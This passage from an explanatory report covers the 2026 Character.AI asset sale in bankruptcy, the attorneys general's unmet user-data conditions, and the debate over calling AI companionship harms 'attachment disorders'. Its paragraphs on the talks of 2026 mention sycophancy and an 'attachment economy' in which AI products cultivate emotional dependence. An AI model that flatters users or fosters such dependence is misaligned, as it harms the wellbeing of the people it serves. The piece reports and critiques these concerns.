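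As of 5 December 2026, the sale still needs court approval, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia had asked for nine conditions on the handling of user data. Rijo (2026) found none of them in the draft contract examined in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

The terms of the sale expose a weakness in the balance-sheet argument. Character.AI is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, families with unsettled claims would generally have to pursue what is left of the old company, or other defendants such as Google, while the app continues under a new owner that isn't liable for those claims. Liability can still deter future companies, but it works less well on a start-up whose investors can lose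 only what they put in, unless courts also hold the larger firms behind it responsible.

### "Attachment disorders" and the talks of 2026

In February 2026 the Indian forum Synapse posted *We need a new phrase*, a talk in which Barcay gave the argument a more clinical name, "AI attachment disorders". In its description, Synapse says that generative AI has begun a race for people's emotions, and lists sycophancy, "AI psychosis" and the rise of the attachment economy among his subjects.

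"Attachment economy" is CHT's term for a market in which companies profit from people's emotional bonds with AI. Barcay doesn't use it in his Persuasion essay, where he writes of races for intimacy and for context. Project Liberty, not Barcay, wrote in its newsletter that social media optimises for attention and AI for attachment, and it preferred the label "intimacy economy". Barcay told the newsletter that people will use the AI product that "just gets you".

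The fullest account of the attachment economy is the Center for Humane Technology's *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We're Not Ready*, which presents the views of Zak Stein, a researcher who founded a coalition on AI's psychological harms. Stein starts from child development, in which infants form attachment bonds with their caregivers that become a template for later relationships. He thinks the most widespread harm from AI will be "subclinical attachment disorders", in which people come to prefer intimacy with machines without becoming ill enough for a diagnosis. He also suggests that hours spent trying to read a mind that isn't there could bring on psychosis-like states, a hypothesis about the brain that is far more specific than anything in Barcay's essay.

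The phrase wasn't entirely new: the researcher Robert Mahari had discussed "digital attachment disorders" in October 2024, in a podcast published as Frazier, Mahari and Patja (2024), *Robert Mahari on Addictive Intelligence, Digital Attachment Disorders, and Other AI-related Concerns*. No such disorder is a recognised diagnosis. A new name may help people describe what is happening to them, but it can also make a hypothesis sound like an established illness.

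In June, Barcay took part in a VivaTech panel called "Love, Loneliness, and Algorithms: Inside Our Relationships with AI". Résidence Tallard lists the other speakers as Chloé Clavel, Mariam Zaidi and Dor Skuler, whose company makes a companion robot for older people. The robot is a useful test of Barcay's position because many of its users live alone and may otherwise have no company. The residency also quotes him on its page as saying that technology is always about "what kind of humans we become". He had made a similar point the year before, using the example of Churchill's benches.
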